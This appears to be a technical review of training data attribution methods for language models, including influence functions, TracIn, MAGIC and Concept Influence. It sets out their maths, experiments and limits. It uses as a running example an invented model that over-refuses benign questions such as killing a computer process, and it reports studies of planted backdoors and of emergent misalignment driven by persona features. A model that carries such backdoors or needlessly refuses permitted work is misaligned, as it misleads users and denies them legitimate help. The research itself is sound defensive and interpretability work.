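Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's own share of the average, which amounts to deleting it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

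$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

A slight increase in $\epsilon$ adds a little of the gradient from $z$. It also moves the parameters, which changes the gradients from all the examples. These two effects have to cancel if the sum is to stay at zero. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ expresses this as

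$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2 L(z_i, \theta^*)$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in $f$. Multiplying by $-1/n$, the value of $\epsilon$ for deletion, gives the first-order estimate:

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

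The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the average loss. These measure how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, and the inverse of $H$ converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. Suppose an example pushes with strength 1 in each of two directions, and the loss has a curvature of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The parameters move 0.1 in the first direction before the gradients balance again, and 10 in the second. An example can therefore get a high score by pushing in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains.

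The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, as Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge. Training rarely runs to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. A common fix is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. But according to earlier work that they cite, the standard fixes also change what is being estimated, so the result is no longer the effect of leaving the example out.

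### The same calculation for a mean

The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. If the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta^* = 4$. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. If the property is the mean itself, the first-order estimate for deleting 10 is $-6/4 = -1.5$. The true change is $-2$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

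The estimate is too small because deleting 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, which the formula keeps fixed. Dividing $-1.5$ by the remaining 0.75 gives exactly $-2$. The same factor applies to all four numbers, so ranking them by their estimates would still be correct. The estimate of $-1.5$ would be exact if 10 were replaced with 4 instead of deleted, because a 4 exerts no pull on a mean of 4.

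The effect of deleting a group of examples can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Deleting only 3 raises the mean by about 0.33, and deleting only 10 lowers it by 2, for a sum of about $-1.67$. Deleting both leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, a change of $-2.5$. The first-order estimate for a group is always the sum of the individual estimates, here $0.25 - 1.5 = -1.25$, or half the true effect. Even the sign of an example's influence can depend on the rest of the data. Deleting 3 raises the mean while 10 is present but lowers it from 2 to 1.5 once 10 is gone.

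An example's influence also depends on which property is chosen. Deleting 10 moves the mean much further than deleting 3 does, but deleting either one moves the median from 2.5 to 2.

### How the methods estimate influence

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. K-FAC, a method from 2015, makes the problem manageable by replacing the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and ignoring interactions between layers. It also describes each layer with two much smaller matrices, one for the activations that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its output. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's estimate of the curvature in each direction by making another pass through the training data. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time.

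Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. Its score is the product of two gradients, one for the training example and one for the property, as in the formula for the spillover from a single training step. TracIn (2020) computes these products at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each by the learning rate at that point, and adds them up.

Datamodels (2022) trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a regression that predicts the property of interest from the examples included in each subset. TRAK (2023) avoids most of that computation by compressing each gradient into a short list of numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. Biderman and colleagues group both with methods that define attribution in terms of reshuffling the data and retraining.

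MAGIC (2025) is about one particular training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the initial parameters and the data order are fixed, the final model depends only on the weight of each example. MAGIC works backwards through every optimiser update to compute the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each weight. It doesn't need to approximate the Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

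The table is based on the classification by Li and colleagues, with datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC added. The property is usually the loss on a chosen response, though most methods can use another property.

| Method | Change to the data | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Delete the example | Full retraining |
| Influence function, including EK-FAC | Change its weight very slightly | Move to a new minimum close to the old one |
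| Gradient similarity | Train on the example once more | One further step from the finished model |
| TracIn | Give it slightly more weight | The actual run, sampled at checkpoints |
| Datamodels, TRAK | Leave out subsets of examples | Retraining, averaged over runs |
| MAGIC | Change its weight very slightly | The actual run, with its seed and data order |

Some methods start from the output and measure how changing the model to favour or disfavour it affects the loss on training examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of the finished model to make its own output slightly more likely, and another to make it slightly less likely. It then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The score has no sign, so an example that made the output less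 likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

### Different questions and bad estimates

Li and colleagues give two reasons why rankings differ: specification mismatch, where methods estimate different quantities, and approximation error, where methods estimate the same quantity with different accuracy. The two are hard to tell apart in a language model because calculating the true values requires too much compute. Li and colleagues therefore began with a simple clothing-image classifier whose loss has a single minimum, and computed the influences exactly.

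Kendall's $\tau$ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and $-1$ for reversed ones. Ranking training examples by their effect on the loss on a test picture and by their effect on the raw output for its correct class (the logit) gave a $\tau$ of 0.41, so the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order. Neither ranking involved estimation, so the disagreement came from the choice of property. Rankings based on deleting an example and on raising its weight agreed almost perfectly when the increase was tiny ($\tau = 0.98$) and less well when it was large (0.77). The largest difference came from the training process. Rankings based on one further gradient step and on the inverse Hessian had a $\tau$ of 0.04, hardly better than chance.

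In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept all three choices fixed and compared each first-order estimate with the exact value. Agreement fell as the change to the model grew, except for the logit, which in this classifier is a linear function of the parameters. A better estimator could reduce this approximation error, but it could not remove the disagreement between a ranking by loss and a ranking by logit.

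They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 school science questions. They had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in 500 of the training examples, and the explanation with one from a different question in another 500. They scored each ranking by how well it put the corrupted examples first, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.1. For the wrong answers, methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 when the property was the logit of the answer or its margin over the next best choice, and between 0.11 and 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. For the swapped explanations, the explanation loss worked better, with gradient similarity scoring 0.60 using that loss and 0.24 using the answer margin.

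Another version of the experiment planted a backdoor. In 500 examples, a phrase appeared in one context with a wrong answer, and in another 500 the same phrase appeared in a different context with the right answer. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer in 80.9% of cases where the phrase appeared in the first context. On the same model and data, TracIn found the harmful examples with a score of 0.87 using the answer logit, 0.48 using the loss on the whole response, and 0.10, no better than chance, using the loss on the explanation.

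Li and colleagues then removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer logit and trained again. The backdoor's success rate dropped to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed exactly the harmful examples. This is good evidence for the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't show that each example's score was accurate. About 84% of the removed examples were harmful, so roughly 80 harmful ones must have stayed in the data, where they had almost no effect by themselves. Results were weaker for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned the backdoor less reliably. TracIn scored 0.46 on that model, and a simple comparison of internal representations scored 0.63.

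Whether a disagreement counts as a mismatch or an error depends on what the reader of the ranking wants to know. Gradient similarity is a good estimate of what happens if the finished model takes one more small training step on an example. If the developer wants to know what would have happened had the model been trained without that example, the same score is a bad estimate.

### One run or many

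MAGIC has an exactness guarantee for one run, so it is a good test of how useful such a guarantee is. Lee and colleagues trained small models of 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, instructions in words, and short pieces of code. They trained the models on problems that multiply and then add, and tested them on 200 problems that add and then multiply.

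The scores were checked by deleting random sets of 512-token training blocks, retraining from the same checkpoint in the same order, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. MAGIC failed on a full run of 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step traced back, or about tenfold every 500 steps, until 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping this growth produced scores that the computer could represent, but their correlation with the retraining results was only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which is compatible with chance.

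MAGIC was very accurate over short stretches. In four windows of 100 steps with the larger model, the median correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Lee and colleagues tried a simple gradient product on two of these windows, and it reached only 0.21 and 0.13. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, correlations were between 0.57 and 0.94 over windows of 100 steps, 0.28 over a window of 200, and $-0.08$ over one of 400. The derivative describes an infinitesimal change in weight, whereas deletion is a finite change whose consequences can build up over hundreds of steps.

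The scores also did not carry over from one run to another. When Lee and colleagues changed only the batch size, the optimiser or the damping, the rankings for the same blocks had correlations between $-0.01$ and 0.09. Across random seeds, the correlations were between 0.00 and 0.08. A block among the most helpful 5% in one run was hardly more likely than any other to be among the most helpful 5% in the next. Each ranking could still be accurate for its own run, but it was almost useless for choosing which blocks to keep for another.

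The formats were more stable. In every run, worked examples and isolated facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, usually by a factor of two or more until the model had nearly mastered the task. The helpful and harmful scores largely cancelled, so the average score for each format was small and changed sign between windows. Yet when all the worked examples were deleted and the model was trained for eight passes, it solved 0 of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same number of random blocks were deleted. It solved 126 when the isolated facts were deleted. Adding up the block scores would have given little indication of these results. The comparison isn't a strict test of additivity, because the deletion runs were much longer than the scored windows. Worked examples also share the format of the test problems, so they may have taught the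 model how to lay out an answer as well as how to calculate it.

How much of this applies to SFT is an open question. Fine-tuning runs are often short, which should help, but they also tend to use small batches, and in the smaller model a window with 64 blocks per step reached a correlation of only 0.08. Lee and colleagues could not separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps, because smaller batches meant more steps. Other research that Sindlinger and colleagues cite also finds that leave-one-out effects are very sensitive to randomness in training, so the instability is probably not specific to MAGIC.

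### Whether high-scoring examples are relevant

Most people expect the top examples in an influence ranking to relate to the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this for pretraining, using GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four grammatical patterns, such as agreement between a noun and a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"), and a set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each pattern or fact, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the relevant sentences. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence scores could find the removed sentences.

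Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the score for an incorrect sentence ("the boy hurt herself") from the score for the correct one, because much of a ranking came from what the two sentences have in common. This subtraction was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore" that normally require a negation. It corresponds to asking why one thing happened *rather than* another.

With the largest text collection, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", compared with only 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both entities. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25, a standard word-matching search method, found reflexive pronouns 100% of the time.

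That doesn't make word matching a better measure of influence. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were partly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee", and may have helped the model learn the pattern. Two thirds of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two entities. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained without the whole group of relevant sentences, but not without each high-ranking sentence individually, so they can't tell whether a surprising sentence is a real influence or a mistake by the estimator. They do suspect the estimator in the case of the top sentences for facts that had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which made up about 22% of the total. They attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

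The facts also show how hard it is to isolate a cause in text. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and for some facts the model trained without them did better. For instance, removing the sentences about Warsaw eliminated it as a competing answer to Prague for the capital of the Czech Republic. All these results come from one seed per setting.

### How far the methods agree

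Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on fine-tuned models. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, and had each method score 1,000 random documents per model. The methods fell into four groups, depending on whether they used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or overlapping words. Methods within a group mostly represented documents similarly but ranked them only moderately alike. Agreement between groups was low, and this pattern held across models and datasets.

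They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same group. Some gradient methods predicted each other well even though their full rankings had almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual examples without agreeing on the whole ranking. But their predictor fits a single weight for each test input, and that weight may be negative, so it also succeeds when one method reverses the other's order. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero may therefore mean that two methods agree on some inputs and rank documents in opposite orders on others, which would make it risky to replace a method that needs a lot of compute with one that needs little.

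In the examples Schoenegger and Roth read closely, methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings often placed safety refusals close to other responses of a similar kind, including statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. If the invented model's training data contained such statements, they might rank high for the process question although they have nothing to do with violence. Word matching often picked up repeated prompt templates instead. Schoenegger and Roth did no retraining to check which method was right, and agreement between two methods wouldn't settle it either, since both might make the same error.

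### Offering a ranking as an explanation

Any method that scores 200 pairs produces a top ten, even if the scores are pure noise. A developer who says that ten pairs explain the refusal of the process question therefore has to specify the property, the change to the data and the training process, and then run the experiment her claim describes. If the claim is about deletion, she should delete the ten pairs together, because the combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate scores. As a control, she should also delete ten randomly chosen refusals in a separate run.

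A developer who wants to make a claim about the model she released needs to retrain with the same seed and data order. To make a claim about the dataset, she has to repeat both deletions over several seeds. Her conclusion might then be: "Averaged over ten seeds, deleting these ten pairs lowers the refusal rate on the process question from 0.60 to 0.35, and deleting ten random refusals lowers it to 0.57." This is a much narrower claim than "these pairs made the model refuse", but another developer could check it.

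The order within the top ten is even less reliable. If the 100 refusals in the training data are largely interchangeable, small chance differences in training determine which comes first, and the neighbour pair's place above the pair about the colleague is not meaningful. A developer who only needs to decide which pairs to read first can accept a much rougher ranking, and a search for the word "kill" may work just as well.

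## Can training examples be tied to the mechanism inside the model?

The property $f$ in the influence formula can describe the model's internals as well as its output. If $f$ is the activity of a violence feature, for example, a training pair with a high score is a candidate cause of part of the mechanism. Two methods from 2026 take this approach, one for internal units such as attention heads and the other for directions in the activations.

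### From an attention head to its training data

An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key matrices control which tokens it attends to, and its value and output matrices control what it copies. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely to come next.

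Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads to pretraining text in four steps:

1. Choose the head and find the stretch of training in which it forms. In the smallest model, the head's score for induction-like attention rose steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000.
2. Define a probe of its function. Chen, Luo and Pan gave the model sequences of random tokens that repeat, and measured how much the head's own output raised the logit of the correct next token. Random tokens keep the head from relying on familiar phrases.
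3. Compute each training sample's influence on the probe, using only the head's own parameters $\theta_u$:
$$I_u(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_u} f_{\text{probe}}^{\top}\, H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u} L(z)$$
Here $H_u$ is the curvature for those parameters, estimated with EK-FAC. The minus sign appears because the score is for giving a sample more weight instead of deleting it.
4. Delete or duplicate the top-scoring samples, train again, and compare the result with the same change to random samples.

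They did this for Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, keeping the original settings, data order and seeds. For the 14M model, they scored 1,024,000 samples and selected the top 100,000. They selected at most about 10% of the scored samples in each run, except for the duplication run with the largest model, where they selected 12%. To delete a sample, they masked its gradient, so it stayed in the batch but had no effect on the parameters.

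Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The same changes to random samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

However, the scores eventually converged to similar levels whether the selected samples had been deleted or duplicated. Induction heads also continued to develop when Chen, Luo and Pan masked a random 95% of the samples in the window. The selected samples therefore explain how early a head became strong, but not why the model has induction heads at all, which Chen, Luo and Pan attribute to the training distribution as a whole. They call the selected samples necessary for the circuit's development, although the samples affected only its speed.

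Something specific in that distribution could still be the cause. The top samples were full of repetition. They included XML files, LaTeX, code, database rows and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". Neither experiment removed all the repetition, and a random 5% of the data still contains plenty of it. A model trained on text without repeated patterns might never form an induction head, but neither experiment trained such a model.

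There is better evidence that repetition affects the speed. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model extract about 900 structural patterns from the top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the 14M model's induction score at the end of the window from 0.432 to 0.485. For the 160M model, patterns taken from the 14M model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the 160M model raised it only to 0.521. New examples with the same structure thus had the same kind of effect, as expected if structure is the cause. The selected samples also worked better than a control set matched for repeated two- and three-token phrases, so repetition of short phrases is not the whole cause.

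Chen, Luo and Pan also measured in-context learning, the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. It improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. This is consistent with induction heads causing the improvement, but repetitive data might also help in-context learning in other ways. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible.

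### From pretraining to fine-tuning

All of this evidence comes from pretraining small models that started without induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan also computed scores for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them. The procedure could be applied to SFT with little change. A developer could choose a head that contributes to refusals, define a probe with prompts about killing processes and killing people, score the 200 pairs, and retrain without the ten highest-scoring ones.

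The finding about speed may not carry over to fine-tuning, though. In pretraining, the remaining text keeps pushing the model in the same direction for thousands of steps, so a delayed head can catch up. A fine-tuning run on 200 pairs may end after a few passes. If ten of the pairs make a link between violence and refusal form twice as fast, removing them could leave the link weak in the released model. Training for longer with the other 90 refusals might remove this difference. To find out, the developer would have to compare the runs with and without the ten pairs at several points in training, not only at the end.

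The choice of parameters is also a problem for SAE features. The restriction to a unit's own parameters makes sense for an attention head, whose matrices are part of the model. But the weights that define an SAE feature belong to a separate autoencoder, and fine-tuning the language model does not change them. For SAE features, Chen, Luo and Pan give examples of top samples, such as LaTeX text for a LaTeX feature, but no retraining results. To attribute a feature to fine-tuning data, a researcher needs the gradient of its activity with respect to the language model's parameters.

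### Attribution to a direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use this gradient. They take a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that stands for a concept, such as an SAE feature or a direction for "evil" responses, and define the property as the model's activity along it:

$$f_{\mathbf{v}}(x) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}_\ell(x)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for a test input $x$. The rest of the calculation is an ordinary influence function.

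Tying training examples to a direction inside the model is meant to avoid matches on incidental wording. In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech in passing. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by SAE feature to see which topics had the most influence. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When they measured influence on the "evil" direction instead, the top features concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and came almost entirely from the harmful half of the training data.

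For the main tests, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and maths solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, trained new models on selected parts of the data, and had a language model score their answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score considerably. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a much more "evil" model than training on everything. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a score near 1, and training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high. Some of this increase may come from leaving out the harmless half. Comparing the selected examples with an equally large random sample of harmful ones would better test the claim that a few examples dominate.

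The comparison between methods doesn't have this problem, since they all selected from the same data. Kowal and colleagues report in their results that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset and trait, although they claim only comparable performance in the abstract.

They also derive two faster methods. Projection difference compares the training response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model would give to the same prompt:

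$$P(z) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \left[\mathbf{a}(x, y) - \mathbf{a}(x, y')\right]$$

The vector filter uses only the first term. If a training response measures 5 along the direction and the model's own response measures 4.8, the vector filter gives a score of 5 and projection difference gives 0.2. The score of 0.2 is a better guide to what training would change, because the model already responds almost that way. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian.

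The derivation leaves out the Hessian and then a second matrix, which describes how a change in the activations on the training prompt carries over to the test prompt. Replacing the second matrix with the identity assumes that the change carries over in full. But in the refusal example, the developer wants to know how far training on "kill my neighbour" carries over to "kill a process". The shortcut worked well for harmful opinions and medical advice, where the training responses themselves resemble the trait. It was much less reliable for the maths mistakes, which don't look evil even if training on many of them makes a model score higher for "evil", and there the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

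The vector filter did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. This raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained only on the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest, the model also scored 67 for instruction following, but its "evil" score was 0.8.

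That result is useful to the developer, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because removing text that resembles a trait could reduce the trait whether or not the model produces that trait through direction $\mathbf{v}$. A more direct test would be to train on the top-ranked examples while blocking changes along $\mathbf{v}$. If the model still became more "evil", the examples must also have worked through another mechanism.

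### New mechanisms or stronger old ones

The invented starting model was already a chat model, so it probably had features for violence and for refusal before it saw the 200 pairs. The pairs may only have strengthened the connection between them. In that case the fine-tuning data explains the connection, but the two features came from earlier training.

It is hard to measure whether SFT builds new mechanisms or adjusts existing ones, partly because the two can look alike. *TuCo* (2025) idealises fine-tuning as adding new circuits to those of the pretrained model. At each layer, it runs the fine-tuned and original versions on the same input and attributes the difference in their outputs to fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning had doubled the strength of an existing circuit, the difference would equal that circuit's original output, just as if fine-tuning had added a second copy.

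Circuit studies give mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning adjusts existing circuits or creates new ones. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) claims that post-training tunes a mechanism for routing cues that the pretrained model already has. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) reports that circuits shift during fine-tuning. On four tasks, circuits from a method designed to anticipate the effect of training matched those of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B more closely than circuits found in the starting parameters did. A circuit can shift without being new, for example if the relative importance of its components changes.

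Comparing a model's layers before and after fine-tuning suggests where the changes are. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's two versions represented inputs very similarly until the last layers. In the 32B model, a similarity measure stayed above 0.98 for most layers and dropped to about 0.94 in the final one.

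The layers that change most are not necessarily the most useful ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues put LoRA adapters in only one intermediate fifth of OLMo2-7B's layers, the model scored 37.5% on a maths test, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. The smallest model scored 13.5% when they trained only the final fifth of its layers, compared with 19% when they trained all of them. They also replaced blocks of layers in a base model with their fine-tuned counterparts, but accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to show which layers carry the new behaviour.

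Chopra concludes that refusal training, unlike training on other tasks, mainly affects early layers, because it switched 30 features on or off at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B and 10 at layer 22. Training on the other tasks never affected more features at layer 7 than at layer 22. But Chopra looked up the ten most affected features for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so the counts show only that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by the overall similarity of the features, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

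A more robust finding is that training also changed features with no obvious connection to the task. Of the ten features Chopra examined at layer 22 after training on logical inference, four concerned computer code. So a feature that changed during fine-tuning may have nothing to do with the behaviour the developer wants to explain.

### Persona features

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples becomes harmful much more broadly, is the best-studied case of adjustment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the pretrained base model of GPT-4o, before any chat training. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was the most effective at making the original chat model misaligned when they artificially activated it. This feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable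 characters in pretraining text, and on attempts to make the assistant adopt a different persona in chats.

The SAE was trained on the base model, so the feature must have existed before the harmful fine-tuning. This supports the view that fine-tuning strengthened something already there. But the method can't rule out that fine-tuning also built something new, because an SAE trained beforehand has no feature for it.

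Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, then looked for features that were more active in the harmful version. This comparison removes changes due to the field alone. Most of the features that changed had no clear connection with harm, but some concerned sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to remove the assistant's restrictions.

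They selected 126 features by their descriptions and increased them one at a time in the models trained on good advice. Only 25 produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, did so in 62% of responses, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never worked. The size of a feature's change during fine-tuning also did not predict how well it worked, so measuring that change can't replace intervening on the feature.

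A feature that can produce a behaviour may not be the reason a fine-tuned model shows it, so Vetter and colleagues also reduced the same features in the misaligned models. In Gemma 2, reducing one feature brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fields. But reducing the features that had been best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it, so the fine-tuned models were probably also producing harmful answers in other ways.

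### The origin of a persona

If persona features already exist in the base model, the next step is to find the text that produced them. The pretraining data of the four models is not public, so Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each one activated a feature. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts.

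This ranking measures whether the model recognises something in a document, and a model can recognise a villain in a text it has never seen. A document that activates the feature therefore need not have helped to create it. Vetter and colleagues say that their attribution is correlational. The direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they say would have cost too much.

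Vetter and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on the documents could cause misalignment. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased its activity for 21 of 23 features, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. For three of the features, they also turned documents into prompt-response pairs, keeping the human author's content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with just under 10% incoherent answers. New pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0% misalignment.

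The content of the documents therefore matters, and so does either the form of the pairs or the style of text written by a language model. The study could not separate the effects of the last two. The result also shows that activating a feature in training is not enough to change the behaviour associated with it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. A web page about a villain would strengthen the villain feature without leading the model to respond to users as a villain.

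On this account, pretraining text explains why the model had a harmful persona that could be strengthened, and fine-tuning on harmful advice explains why the assistant adopted it. The first claim has much less experimental support than the second, because nobody repeated the pretraining without the text about villains.

### Effects through other units

A unit's activity depends on its own parameters and on its input from earlier units. Suppose a unit multiplies its input $s$ by a weight $w$, with $w = 2$ and $s = 3$, so its activity is 6. Training on one example raises $w$ by 0.1, which adds 0.3 to the activity. Training on another doesn't change $w$ but changes an earlier layer so that $s$ rises by 0.5, which adds 1.0. A calculation restricted to $w$ gives the second example a score of zero, even though that example has the larger effect.

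Mechanistic Data Attribution has this restriction. Induction heads often rely on previous-token heads, and text that improves the earlier head also helps the later one. Chen, Luo and Pan considered adding up the effects along the whole path, but decided the total would mix the two heads' contributions. Concept Influence, by contrast, can include every parameter that affects the direction, but its score does not show which route an example's influence took. Retraining also measures the total effect, so a successful deletion experiment does not confirm that the data acted directly on the chosen unit.

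A developer could test how the training data led to the refusals by retraining the model and then changing its internal activity. She would train one copy of the starting model on the 200 pairs and another on the same pairs plus harmless uses of violent words. Then, while the first copy processes the question about killing a process, she would replace its violence feature's activity with the value from the second copy. If the first copy now gives the command, the lack of harmless examples affected the refusal at least partly through this feature. If it still refuses, the data may have changed a later step, such as how strongly the violence feature leads to refusal. The comparison assumes that the feature has the same meaning in both copies, which she would need to check.

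### One mechanism, several circuits

Induction heads are defined by their function, and a model can have several. In the 14M model, the samples that Chen, Luo and Pan selected for one induction head had about ten times as much influence on the other induction heads as on most other heads. Deleting or duplicating those samples changed the other induction heads too. The samples are therefore tied to induction in general more than to the one head they were selected for.

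In the 160M model, the heads also seemed to compensate for one another. During the interventions, one head's induction score dropped by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Someone who measured only the weakened head would conclude that the data change had damaged induction, even if the model continued repeated patterns as well as before.

A circuit can also become less important as training continues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining on about four trillion tokens. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For most of pretraining, removing the circuit for this task did serious damage, giving it a necessity score of 50–70%. After a final stage of training on selected text, the score was only 9–13%. On another task, removing a small circuit did only as much damage as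 removing a random set of components of the same size.

A developer who traces refusals to one violence feature needs to measure both the feature and the refusal rate after changing the data. The feature could weaken while another part of the model still causes refusals. The refusals could also stop while the feature stays as active as before, if the new data taught the model to distinguish a person from a process at a later layer.

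## How can we find out what policy a model has learned?

The developer guessed the invented model's policy after seeing it refuse a few prompts with violent words. If she guessed wrong, she will search the training data for the cause of a rule that the model doesn't follow. Psychologists who study human judgement face the same problem when they have a record of doctors' or managers' decisions but not of the rules behind them. The psychologists' main method also works on language models.

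### Policy capturing

Policy capturing infers a judge's rule from many of the judge's decisions. A researcher lists the cues available to the judge, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and collects decisions on cases in which the cues vary. She then fits a regression that predicts the decisions:

$$J = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i C_i$$

Here $J$ is the judgement, $C_i$ the value of a cue and $\beta_i$ its weight. For yes-or-no decisions, $J$ is usually the log-odds of a yes, which makes this a logistic regression. The method grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge cannot observe what matters (whether the applicant will repay) and has to infer it from cues. The fitted regression is a surrogate policy.

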